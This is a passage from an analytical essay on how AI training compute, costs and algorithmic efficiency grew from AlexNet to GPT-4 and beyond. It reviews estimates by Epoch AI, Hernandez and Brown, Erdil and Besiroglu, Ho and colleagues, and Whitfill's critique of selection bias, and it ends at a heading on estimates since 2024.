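The same method puts the cost of training AlexNet at roughly $40. Nvidia's K80, a data-centre card from late 2014, cost $5,000 and had a peak speed of 8 trillion FLOP per second. Cottier and colleagues assume that a dollar buys about 38% more chip speed each year, so chips as fast as AlexNet's two cards would have cost about $4,000 in autumn 2012. Their usual allowance for the rest of the computer brings the hardware total to about $6,400. That hardware would have lost about $30 of its value over five and a half days of training, and electricity might have added $10. The true cost was probably lower, since AlexNet ran on consumer cards, which tend to be cheaper.

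The cost of a run therefore rose about a million-fold, from about $40 to about $40 million, while the compute that a dollar bought rose about 45-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly 80% of the growth in compute. If either cost estimate were off by a factor of four, this share would change by less than ten percentage points. An A100 was about 200 times as fast as one of AlexNet's cards, but it was also more expensive, at $15,000.

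At GPT-4's price per operation, AlexNet's training run would have cost about 90 cents. If budgets had stayed at $40, cheaper chips alone would have allowed a run of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in 2023. OpenAI had already used that much in 2018 to train its small GPT-1 model.

Other data also point to spending and parallel hardware as sources of the growth. Epoch AI found that in the largest runs since 2018, the number of chips rose by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of chips by 1.41. Chip speed therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth in compute. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had risen by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1).

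### The slowdown within the decade

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Later analyses found much slower growth.

| Source and models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
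|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, large well-known results | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, all notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Same, ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Same, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Same, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |

The AlphaGo programs are an awkward case because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Estimates for them also differ widely. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, around 200 times the 6.5 × 10^20 in Epoch's list of models since 2010. Epoch's figure may be lower because it leaves out the simulated games.

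Training compute still grew quickly in the early years if the AlphaGo programs are excluded. Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, used an estimated 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier. That is a factor of 11 a year, close to OpenAI's rate. From GNMT to GPT-4, compute grew by a factor of only about 3.5 a year. Both rates depend on the choice of GNMT, whose compute is a rough estimate, but Epoch's fits to many models also show a slowdown around 2018.

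OpenAI's trend becomes misleading if extended for long. A doubling every 3.4 months, continued to March 2023, gives about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Such a run would have cost over $100 billion at GPT-4's price per operation. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the trend, though it expected that growth could continue for several more years. Within months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would become unaffordable.

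Epoch tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could expand quickly on existing clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The costs fit this explanation. Cottier and colleagues estimate AlphaGo Zero's cost at $600,000, so spending on the largest runs rose about 15,000-fold in the five years after AlexNet and about 70-fold in the next five and a half. If the lower estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute is right, its cost was lower too and the contrast is smaller.

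The average growth in training compute from AlexNet to GPT-4, a factor of 5.4 a year, therefore combines fast early growth from a very small base with slower growth later. Epoch found that compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, but that growth for the largest ones also slowed, to about 5 a year, around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models in other fields.

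Epoch tested its summary estimate that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year by starting from GPT-3 and predicting the compute of the largest model in March 2023. It predicted 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits GPT-4 well. This is a weak test, since the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4. Using data only up to June 2020, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the largest, which would have given predictions from 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

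### Growth since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year over the same period. By these figures, spending still accounts for nearly 80% of the growth in compute.

The estimate is weaker for the most recent models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on models from closed laboratories after early 2025. When developers publish nothing about their hardware, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese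 model DeepSeek-V2. The method does not work for models that use a lot of compute while answering, because this raises their scores without more training.

By 2025, there was enough hardware to roughly continue the trend. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do around 70 such runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's took. Fivefold annual growth from March 2023 would have reached about 80 times GPT-4's compute by the date of Lee's estimate, so one run using the whole site would have come close to the trend. It is not publicly known whether any developer has done a run of that size.

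### What limits further growth

Run length has the clearest limit. GPT-4's training run was 17 times as long as AlexNet's, and a year-long run would be only about four times as long as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely and attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2020 to longer runs. Without that third, compute would grow about 2.8 times a year instead of 4.8, unless developers added chips faster.

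The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. The leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a share of 20% becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

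Getting enough power to one place is a bigger problem for developers than paying for it. Energy makes up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a model, according to Cottier and colleagues, but building a one-gigawatt site takes about two years. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Developers can avoid part of the problem by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

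Money limits all of these. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require investment to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Compute would still grow if investment stayed constant, because each year's spending would add new and better chips.

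A second 45-million-fold increase, starting from GPT-4, would require a training run of nearly 10^33 FLOP by 2033. Epoch AI estimated that the supply of chips would allow a run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030, at most about a two-hundredth of that. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate a dollar would buy about 65 times as much compute in 2033 as it did for GPT-4. The run would still cost about $28 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces in a year. AI developers can therefore repeat part of the decade's growth in compute, but they can't repeat all of it at the same pace unless the economy becomes much larger.

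## The falling cost of a fixed result

Training compute grew about 45 million-fold from AlexNet to GPT-4, and over the same years researchers found ways to reach the same results with fewer operations. The simplest way to measure this improvement is to find how much compute later models need to match a past model's result. If a network from 2014 reaches the accuracy of a 2012 network with a quarter of the compute and the same data, the difference comes from better methods. Faster chips do not affect the comparison, because compute is measured in operations, not hours or dollars.

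### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained open-source versions of AlexNet and nine later families of image-recognition networks (VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet, Wide ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet, SqueezeNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet) on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. For a tenth family, EfficientNet, they used figures supplied by its developers. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which the open-source AlexNet achieved. The original had reached about 83%.

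For each network, Hernandez and Brown counted the operations per image and the passes through the photographs before it matched AlexNet. The table lists the networks that set a new record for efficiency.

| Year | Network | Passes | Operations per image (billions) | Total (10^15 FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
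| 2017 | MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

Each total includes a factor of three, because training also has to compute the weight changes. EfficientNet-b0 therefore needed 0.39 billion × 3 × 1.28 million × 4, or 6 × 10^15 FLOP. AlexNet's total is lower than Epoch AI's 4.7 × 10^17, apparently because the counting tool treats a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which does not change the ratios.

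A 44-fold fall in seven years is about five and a half halvings, and Hernandez and Brown give the halving time as 16 months. They compare it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. The two gains multiply, so training a network to AlexNet's level became roughly 480 times cheaper.

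Other kinds of software have improved at a similar rate. Hernandez and Brown cite programs that solve planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On a set of 1,892 such problems, commercial programs became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. The head of a company that sells these programs designed the test, and he had an incentive to show fast progress.

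Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the gain on ImageNet:

- batch normalisation, which keeps the signals between layers within a steady range during training
- residual connections, which let signals skip layers
- sparser connections between neurons
- networks of a more suitable size for the task
- automated searches for better designs

They ran few experiments to separate these ideas, so they do not give each one a share.

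The figure of 44 depends on details of the procedure. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks' training steps shrank, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They tuned these networks very little for the AlexNet target, so more tuning could only have increased the gain. But they counted only the final training run, not the computation used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet.

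### Translation and games

Hernandez and Brown made the same calculation for a higher accuracy on ImageNet and for three other tasks.

| Task | Earlier and later system | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 92.9% top-5 | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b1 | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English to French | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English to French | GNMT, Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
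| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (video game) | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The Transformer matched Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system from 2014, using 61 times less training compute. Seq2Seq used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The Transformer's whole training run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and it matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through.

These rates are less reliable than the one for AlexNet. A tenfold gain in four years implies a halving time of about 14 months, not 17. The comparison with GNMT uses an estimate of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP for that system. Epoch AI's list gives 6.6 × 10^21, which would raise the gain from 9 to over 400. The results for Go and Dota each come from a single research group over a short time. OpenAI's first Dota run also used more compute because the game's makers kept changing the rules during the ten months of training.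 The table is therefore evidence that progress was faster in translation than in image recognition, but it doesn't establish a precise rate.

### GPT-2 for $73

The cost in dollars can fall much faster than the compute required, because it also reflects cheaper chips and cloud services and better use of the hardware. Hernandez and Brown report that in a contest to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy as cheaply as possible, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year.

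The best-known example for language models is GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source program for training language models, beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training it took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

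Steven Byrnes offers a rough split of this factor in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning methods
- 2.5 from optimisation, meaning code that makes better use of a particular set of chips
- 8 from better data

The four numbers multiply to 600, but they are guesses. Only the first is calculated, from Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year. Byrnes writes that he did not check the split in detail and has never trained a language model. He credits data with a large share because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational text, which should help on tests of knowledge.

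If Byrnes is right, better methods brought only a fivefold gain in seven years, compared with a 44-fold gain for image recognition, on unchanged data, in the seven years after AlexNet. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that his estimate is too low. It attributes a roughly twofold gain to one newer optimiser, Muon.

Later nanochat records give some support to the emphasis on data. Karpathy's *nanochat* page (2025) lists a training time of 2.02 hours in March 2026, at a cost of about $48. Changes to the number format, model size and batch size had cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, and switching to another dataset cut it to 2.02. The new dataset thus made training 1.37 times as fast, even though the old one was already carefully selected.

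Another contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, leaves out the effect of cheaper hardware because, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes, all entrants use eight H100 chips. They compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as they can. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. The time fell 31-fold in 22 months, halving about every four and a half months.

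The speedrun can be consistent with Byrnes's split, in which methods and optimisation together account for a factor of only 12.5, because he expects large gains from optimisation when the starting point is an early, unpolished program, and he expects them to run out. One speedrun record came from just installing a newer version of a standard software library, which made training 9% faster. METR also cautions that training such a small model probably differs a lot from training one with over 100 billion parameters.

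### GPT-3's compute, five years later

Another way to measure progress is to hold compute fixed and compare performance. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match it. This implies that compute efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to a factor of about 30 to 3,000 over five years.

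OpenAI's *gpt-oss* report gives part of the explanation. The gpt-oss-20b model is a mixture of experts with 20.9 billion parameters, but it uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, while GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion. The same compute can therefore train gpt-oss-20b on nearly 50 times as much text. The comparison reflects a better design, a better balance between model size and data, and probably better text. It also reflects some post-training, since gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers. The models behind Epoch AI's curve do not reason this way, so part of the gain may come from extra compute used when answering.

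### How the choice of target changes the answer

The method's main weakness is that someone has to choose the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated halving times for five levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first guess, and is about 63% for AlexNet. The last column converts each halving time into a yearly gain.

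| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

Later methods save little compute on an easy target because early networks can reach it with a little more. Early networks may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute.

The compute that a new method saves depends on the target error, even when the methods themselves stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old method has an error of 15% + 25%/√C, where C is the training compute in some unit, and a new method has an error of 10% + 25%/√C. To reach an error of 40%, the old method needs 1 unit and the new one 0.69, so the gain, or the ratio of the two, is 1.4. For an error of 20%, they need 25 and 6.25 units, a gain of 4. For 16%, they need 625 and 17.4, a gain of 36. The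 old method never reaches 15%, so at that target the gain is infinite.

The problem is worst near the limit of what current models can do. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, the halving time falls by less than a third, and Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate for AlexNet's accuracy as for ResNet-50's. At 88%, the estimate implies an implausible yearly gain, because few models reach that target and a trend fitted to so few points is unreliable. Epoch AI gives an extreme example from language models, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

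The choice of target does not explain all of the disagreement. At a target of 60%, close to AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is still half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results, which reflect how each network's developers trained it, whereas Hernandez and Brown retrained most of their networks with similar settings. Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate is nine months, which comes from a statistical model without a fixed target.

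### Why repeating a result is easier than reaching a new one

A developer who repeats an old result knows that it is possible and usually knows which design works. The developer may also be able to use a stronger model through distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does not help the developer of the largest model go beyond them.

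Tests can also exaggerate how well a newer model matches an older one. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a reader objects that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that more test questions end up in training data over time. The author accepts both as important limitations.

Measuring only repeated results can also make progress look too slow. Hernandez and Brown's series starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods. They suggest that simply enlarging DQN, a 2013 program for playing video games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They think the steps that first make a result possible are probably a larger part of progress than the savings that follow.

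Holding the target fixed also means comparing ever smaller training runs. EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet with 6 × 10^15 FLOP in 2019, a year after OpenAI had used over 3,000 times as much to train GPT-1. Innovations that work best at large scale therefore contribute little to the measured improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which a miniature Transformer for images did poorly when limited to the compute used for a 1989 network, although Transformers later did very well at image recognition.

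Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, by multiplying OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for about 80% of this growth. They call the estimate speculative and think 25 is probably too low, since new capabilities might represent a gain of 100 or more. Multiplying the 25 by another 100 would reduce compute's share to about 62%.

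## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given result has fallen depend on which result is chosen. Researchers can avoid that choice by fitting one formula to many published models, relating performance to compute, data and publication date. The formula gives a rate of software progress and estimates how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from methods. The main weakness of this approach is that the data come from models that laboratories chose to train, not from controlled experiments.

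### A scaling law with a time term

Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law of Chinchilla's developers and let both of its error terms shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that would remain with unlimited scale. Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants a and b measure how fast the two errors fall each year when N and D stay the same. Ho and colleagues set E to zero in their main fit because they could not estimate it from their data, and report that this barely affects the halving time.

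The halving time follows in four steps:

1. A year of progress multiplies the first error term by e^(−a). Making the model e^(a/α) times larger would have the same effect, so progress is worth a growth rate of a/α in model size.
2. By the same reasoning, progress is worth a growth rate of b/β in data.
3. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to a growth rate in effective compute of a/α + b/β.
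4. The halving time in years is ln 2, or 0.693, divided by that sum.

In the preprint, a is 0.004, α is 0.068, b is 0.036 and β is 0.040. The two growth rates are therefore 0.06 and 0.90, which add up to 0.96. Dividing 0.693 by 0.96 gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of their data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months.

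The data do not reliably show how much of the gain came from needing less text and how much from needing fewer parameters. Taken literally, the coefficients a and b mean that newer models mostly needed less text and hardly any fewer parameters, but neither differs significantly from zero. Resampled fits with a larger a also have a smaller b, so only the combined rate is reasonably stable. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress, Anson Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

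### Image recognition after AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu had applied the same idea to ImageNet two years earlier. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they used the S-shaped function σ, which rises from 0 to 1. With their fitted coefficients, the formula is:

P = σ(u) × σ(v)

u = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

v = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

P is top-1 accuracy, u is effective compute and v is effective data. Compute and the number of images are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, and the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual 63%.

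One year of better methods adds 0.159 to u, as much as using 2.8 times the compute. These coefficients imply that the compute needed to reach a given u halves every 0.693 × 0.154/0.159 years, or about eight months. The average halving time over resampled fits is nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

The interval is wide because there were few models to analyze. Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing collection of 124 image-recognition models and took at most three from any one paper. They excluded networks found by automated search and later re-implementations of old networks, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable. Even so, they had to make the fit favor small coefficients, because about 5% of resampled fits otherwise gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

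The yearly term in v is small and not significantly different from zero. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that better methods mainly improved the use of compute rather than data. The language-model fit gives the opposite split, but it is too unstable to show a real difference between the two fields.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The image formula can also estimate how accurate a network would have been with AlexNet's compute and later methods, or with more compute and AlexNet's methods. Suppose a network from 2016 uses 100 times AlexNet's compute and the same photographs. The formula gives these accuracies:

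| | Methods of 2012 | Methods of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 71.1% |
| 100 times as much | 71.2% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rises by 17.5 points. If the better methods come first, they add 10.4 points and the extra compute adds 7.1. If the compute comes first, it adds 10.5 points and the methods add 7.0. Whichever change comes second adds less, because accuracy is then closer to its ceiling. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 8.7 points for methods and 8.8 for compute, or about half each. With data as a third cause, the calculation averages over all six possible orders.

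Erdil and Besiroglu did this for pairs of well-known networks. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet, and BiT-L and ViT-H/14 are later networks trained on many more images.

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

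From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, compute and methods each account for about 45% of the improvement and data for about 10%. The shares change little when the calculation uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of percentage points. They depend much more on which two networks are compared. Methods account for 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, and 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L.

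Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that methods mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. The formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, and the share credited to methods falls in the later comparisons because compute and data grew so much. The falling share is therefore not evidence that invention slowed down.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. For 231 of them, they had the size, the amount of training text, the date and the perplexity on Penn Treebank or one of two collections of Wikipedia articles. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

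The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula. To compare them, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing model's loss. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in these tests.

The published intervals for the halving time differ considerably, partly because they cover different kinds of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues released the preprint in March 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The last column of the table gives the halving times as yearly gains.

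| Version | Fits included | Halving time in months (interval) | Gain per year (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Preprint | Ten best fits | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred formula | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| NeurIPS | All formulas compared | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |

The preprint's main estimate is a halving time of 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months based on the preferred formula alone. The NeurIPS abstract gives the same estimate but a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which also includes uncertainty about which formula is right. (The body of the NeurIPS paper calls this a 95% interval.) The estimate therefore looks less precise mostly because the second interval includes this additional uncertainty.

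Ho's 2026 essay gives a gain of 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, and explains that the interval comes from updated data. This interval matches the NeurIPS interval in different units, since halving every 22 months is a gain of 1.5 times a year and halving every 2 months is a gain of 64 times. Ho adds that the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code that did not change the numbers much.

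The fast end of these intervals is hard to believe. A 64-fold gain every year for nine years would compound to a factor of about 2 × 10^16. Ho and colleagues write in the NeurIPS version that they are sceptical of such rates and report them for transparency.

As a check, the preprint also measured directly how much compute later models needed to match a given perplexity. This compute halved every 6 to 15 months, depending on the perplexity level chosen. The NeurIPS version reported halving times of 12 months for one level and 17 for another. These estimates imply slower progress than the fitted rates, but each rests on only a handful of models.

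The total gain of 22,000 for 2014 to 2023 is an extrapolation, equal to a halving every seven and a half months for nine years. Over that long, small changes in the rate have large effects on the total, and the preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a total between about 190 and 17 million. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, but they would not expect to find one, because early researchers probably never trained language models with very large amounts of compute.

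### The shares for language models

Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to scaling, which leaves 5 to 40% for better methods, including cleaner data. The table gives some of the comparisons from the NeurIPS version. They start from a 2012 recurrent network, a 2016 LSTM and an early Transformer language model from 2018.

| From | To | Larger model | More text | Better methods |
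|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | LSTM | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

As in image recognition, the share attributed to methods is lower in the later comparisons. The two sets of shares are not directly comparable, because the image recognition shares are of a gain in accuracy and the language modeling shares are of a reduction in perplexity. Ho and colleagues describe the NeurIPS figures as illustrative because the figures leave out the uncertainty in the fitted constants.

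Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress had changed, by allowing one rate before a dividing year and another after it, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the dividing year every time, but the difference was large only for 2017, and there are few models from before then. They do not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they say they could easily have missed a smaller one with their data.

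They also estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a factor to the formula that lowers every Transformer's loss by the same percentage. The best fit was a 5.4% reduction. Loss falls so slowly with compute in their fit that an older design would need 9.6 times the compute to achieve the same reduction (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). The estimate in the preprint was 7.2 times. A factor of 9.6 is about 23% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress.

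The revision changed the estimate for Chinchilla's rule on model size and data much more. The preprint put the gain from the rule at up to 4x at the scale of the largest models, which Epoch AI's summary of the preprint equated with as much as 16 months of progress. The NeurIPS version puts it at 1.25x for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.6x for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

Changes in how researchers tested their models may account for some of the measured progress. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's training portion, while later ones first trained on much larger collections of text. Later models could also use more of the preceding text when predicting a word. By a rough calculation in the paper, the yearly drop in loss from this longer context was 10 to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. Longer context can count as either a better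 method or a change in the test, depending on the definition used.

### The objection from selection bias

The formula assumes that developers who published models on the same date had equally good methods, but some laboratories are ahead of others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that ignoring this difference can distort the estimated rate in either direction, because a laboratory's methods also influence how much data and compute it chooses to use.

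To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that model size is not a limit and that E is zero. The logarithm of the loss is then:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − b × (Y − Y₀) − β × q

The new term q measures how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date. Researchers who fit the formula cannot observe q, so they leave it out. This biases the estimate of β only if q is related to the amount of data, in which case the estimate includes part of q's effect.

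If one laboratory uses ten times as much data as another in a given year, and its methods also make each token worth twice as much, its loss will be what the other would get with 20 times the data. A researcher who sees only the tenfold difference will overestimate β by 30%. The estimated rate of progress is b/β, so it comes out too low. It falls further because datasets grew over the years, and the fit attributes too much of the decline in loss to that growth and too little to the date.

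If laboratories with better methods use *less* data, the errors run the other way and the fit overstates progress. Whitfill proves this under four conditions:

- Datasets grew over time.
- More data lowers the loss.
- Methods improved over time.
- The negative relationship between data and methods is not too strong.

He sees arguments that the published estimates are too low and arguments that they are too high. The skills needed to build a huge dataset may go together with good methods, in which case the estimates are too low. But a laboratory with much better methods could have the leading model without a huge dataset, and if it only wants to lead, it has no reason to collect one. In that case the estimates are too high.

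Whitfill tested the size of the effect with simulated losses, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

### Whether progress is overstated ninefold

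The best-known estimate in Whitfill's note is that the fit may overstate progress by a factor of about nine. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, and selection cannot affect these experiments. Ho and colleagues' preprint gives 0.04. If b is right and β should be 0.37, the rate b/β is about nine times too high. The yearly growth rate in data efficiency would then fall from 0.90 to 0.10, so data efficiency would multiply by 1.1 each year instead of 2.5.

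Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suspected that the range of their data was the cause. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Within that range, their curve and the experimental curve have similar slopes, and the curves clearly diverge only outside it.

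The ninefold figure also conflicts with Whitfill's own simplified formula, because it corrects β and leaves b unchanged. In that formula, the fit gets the average yearly fall in loss right, and its only possible error is in how it divides that fall between data and methods, so a higher β requires a lower b. With a β of 0.37, dataset growth of about 12% a year would explain the whole fall in loss. Datasets for language models grew much faster than that, so methods would have to have got worse over the decade. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.37, and nine is a poor estimate of how far off the fit is.

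The general objection has not been resolved. Ho calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper and accepts that growth could be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill suggests addressing it with either experiments that randomly assign compute or methods, or data on an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing their methods.

### Estimates since 2024

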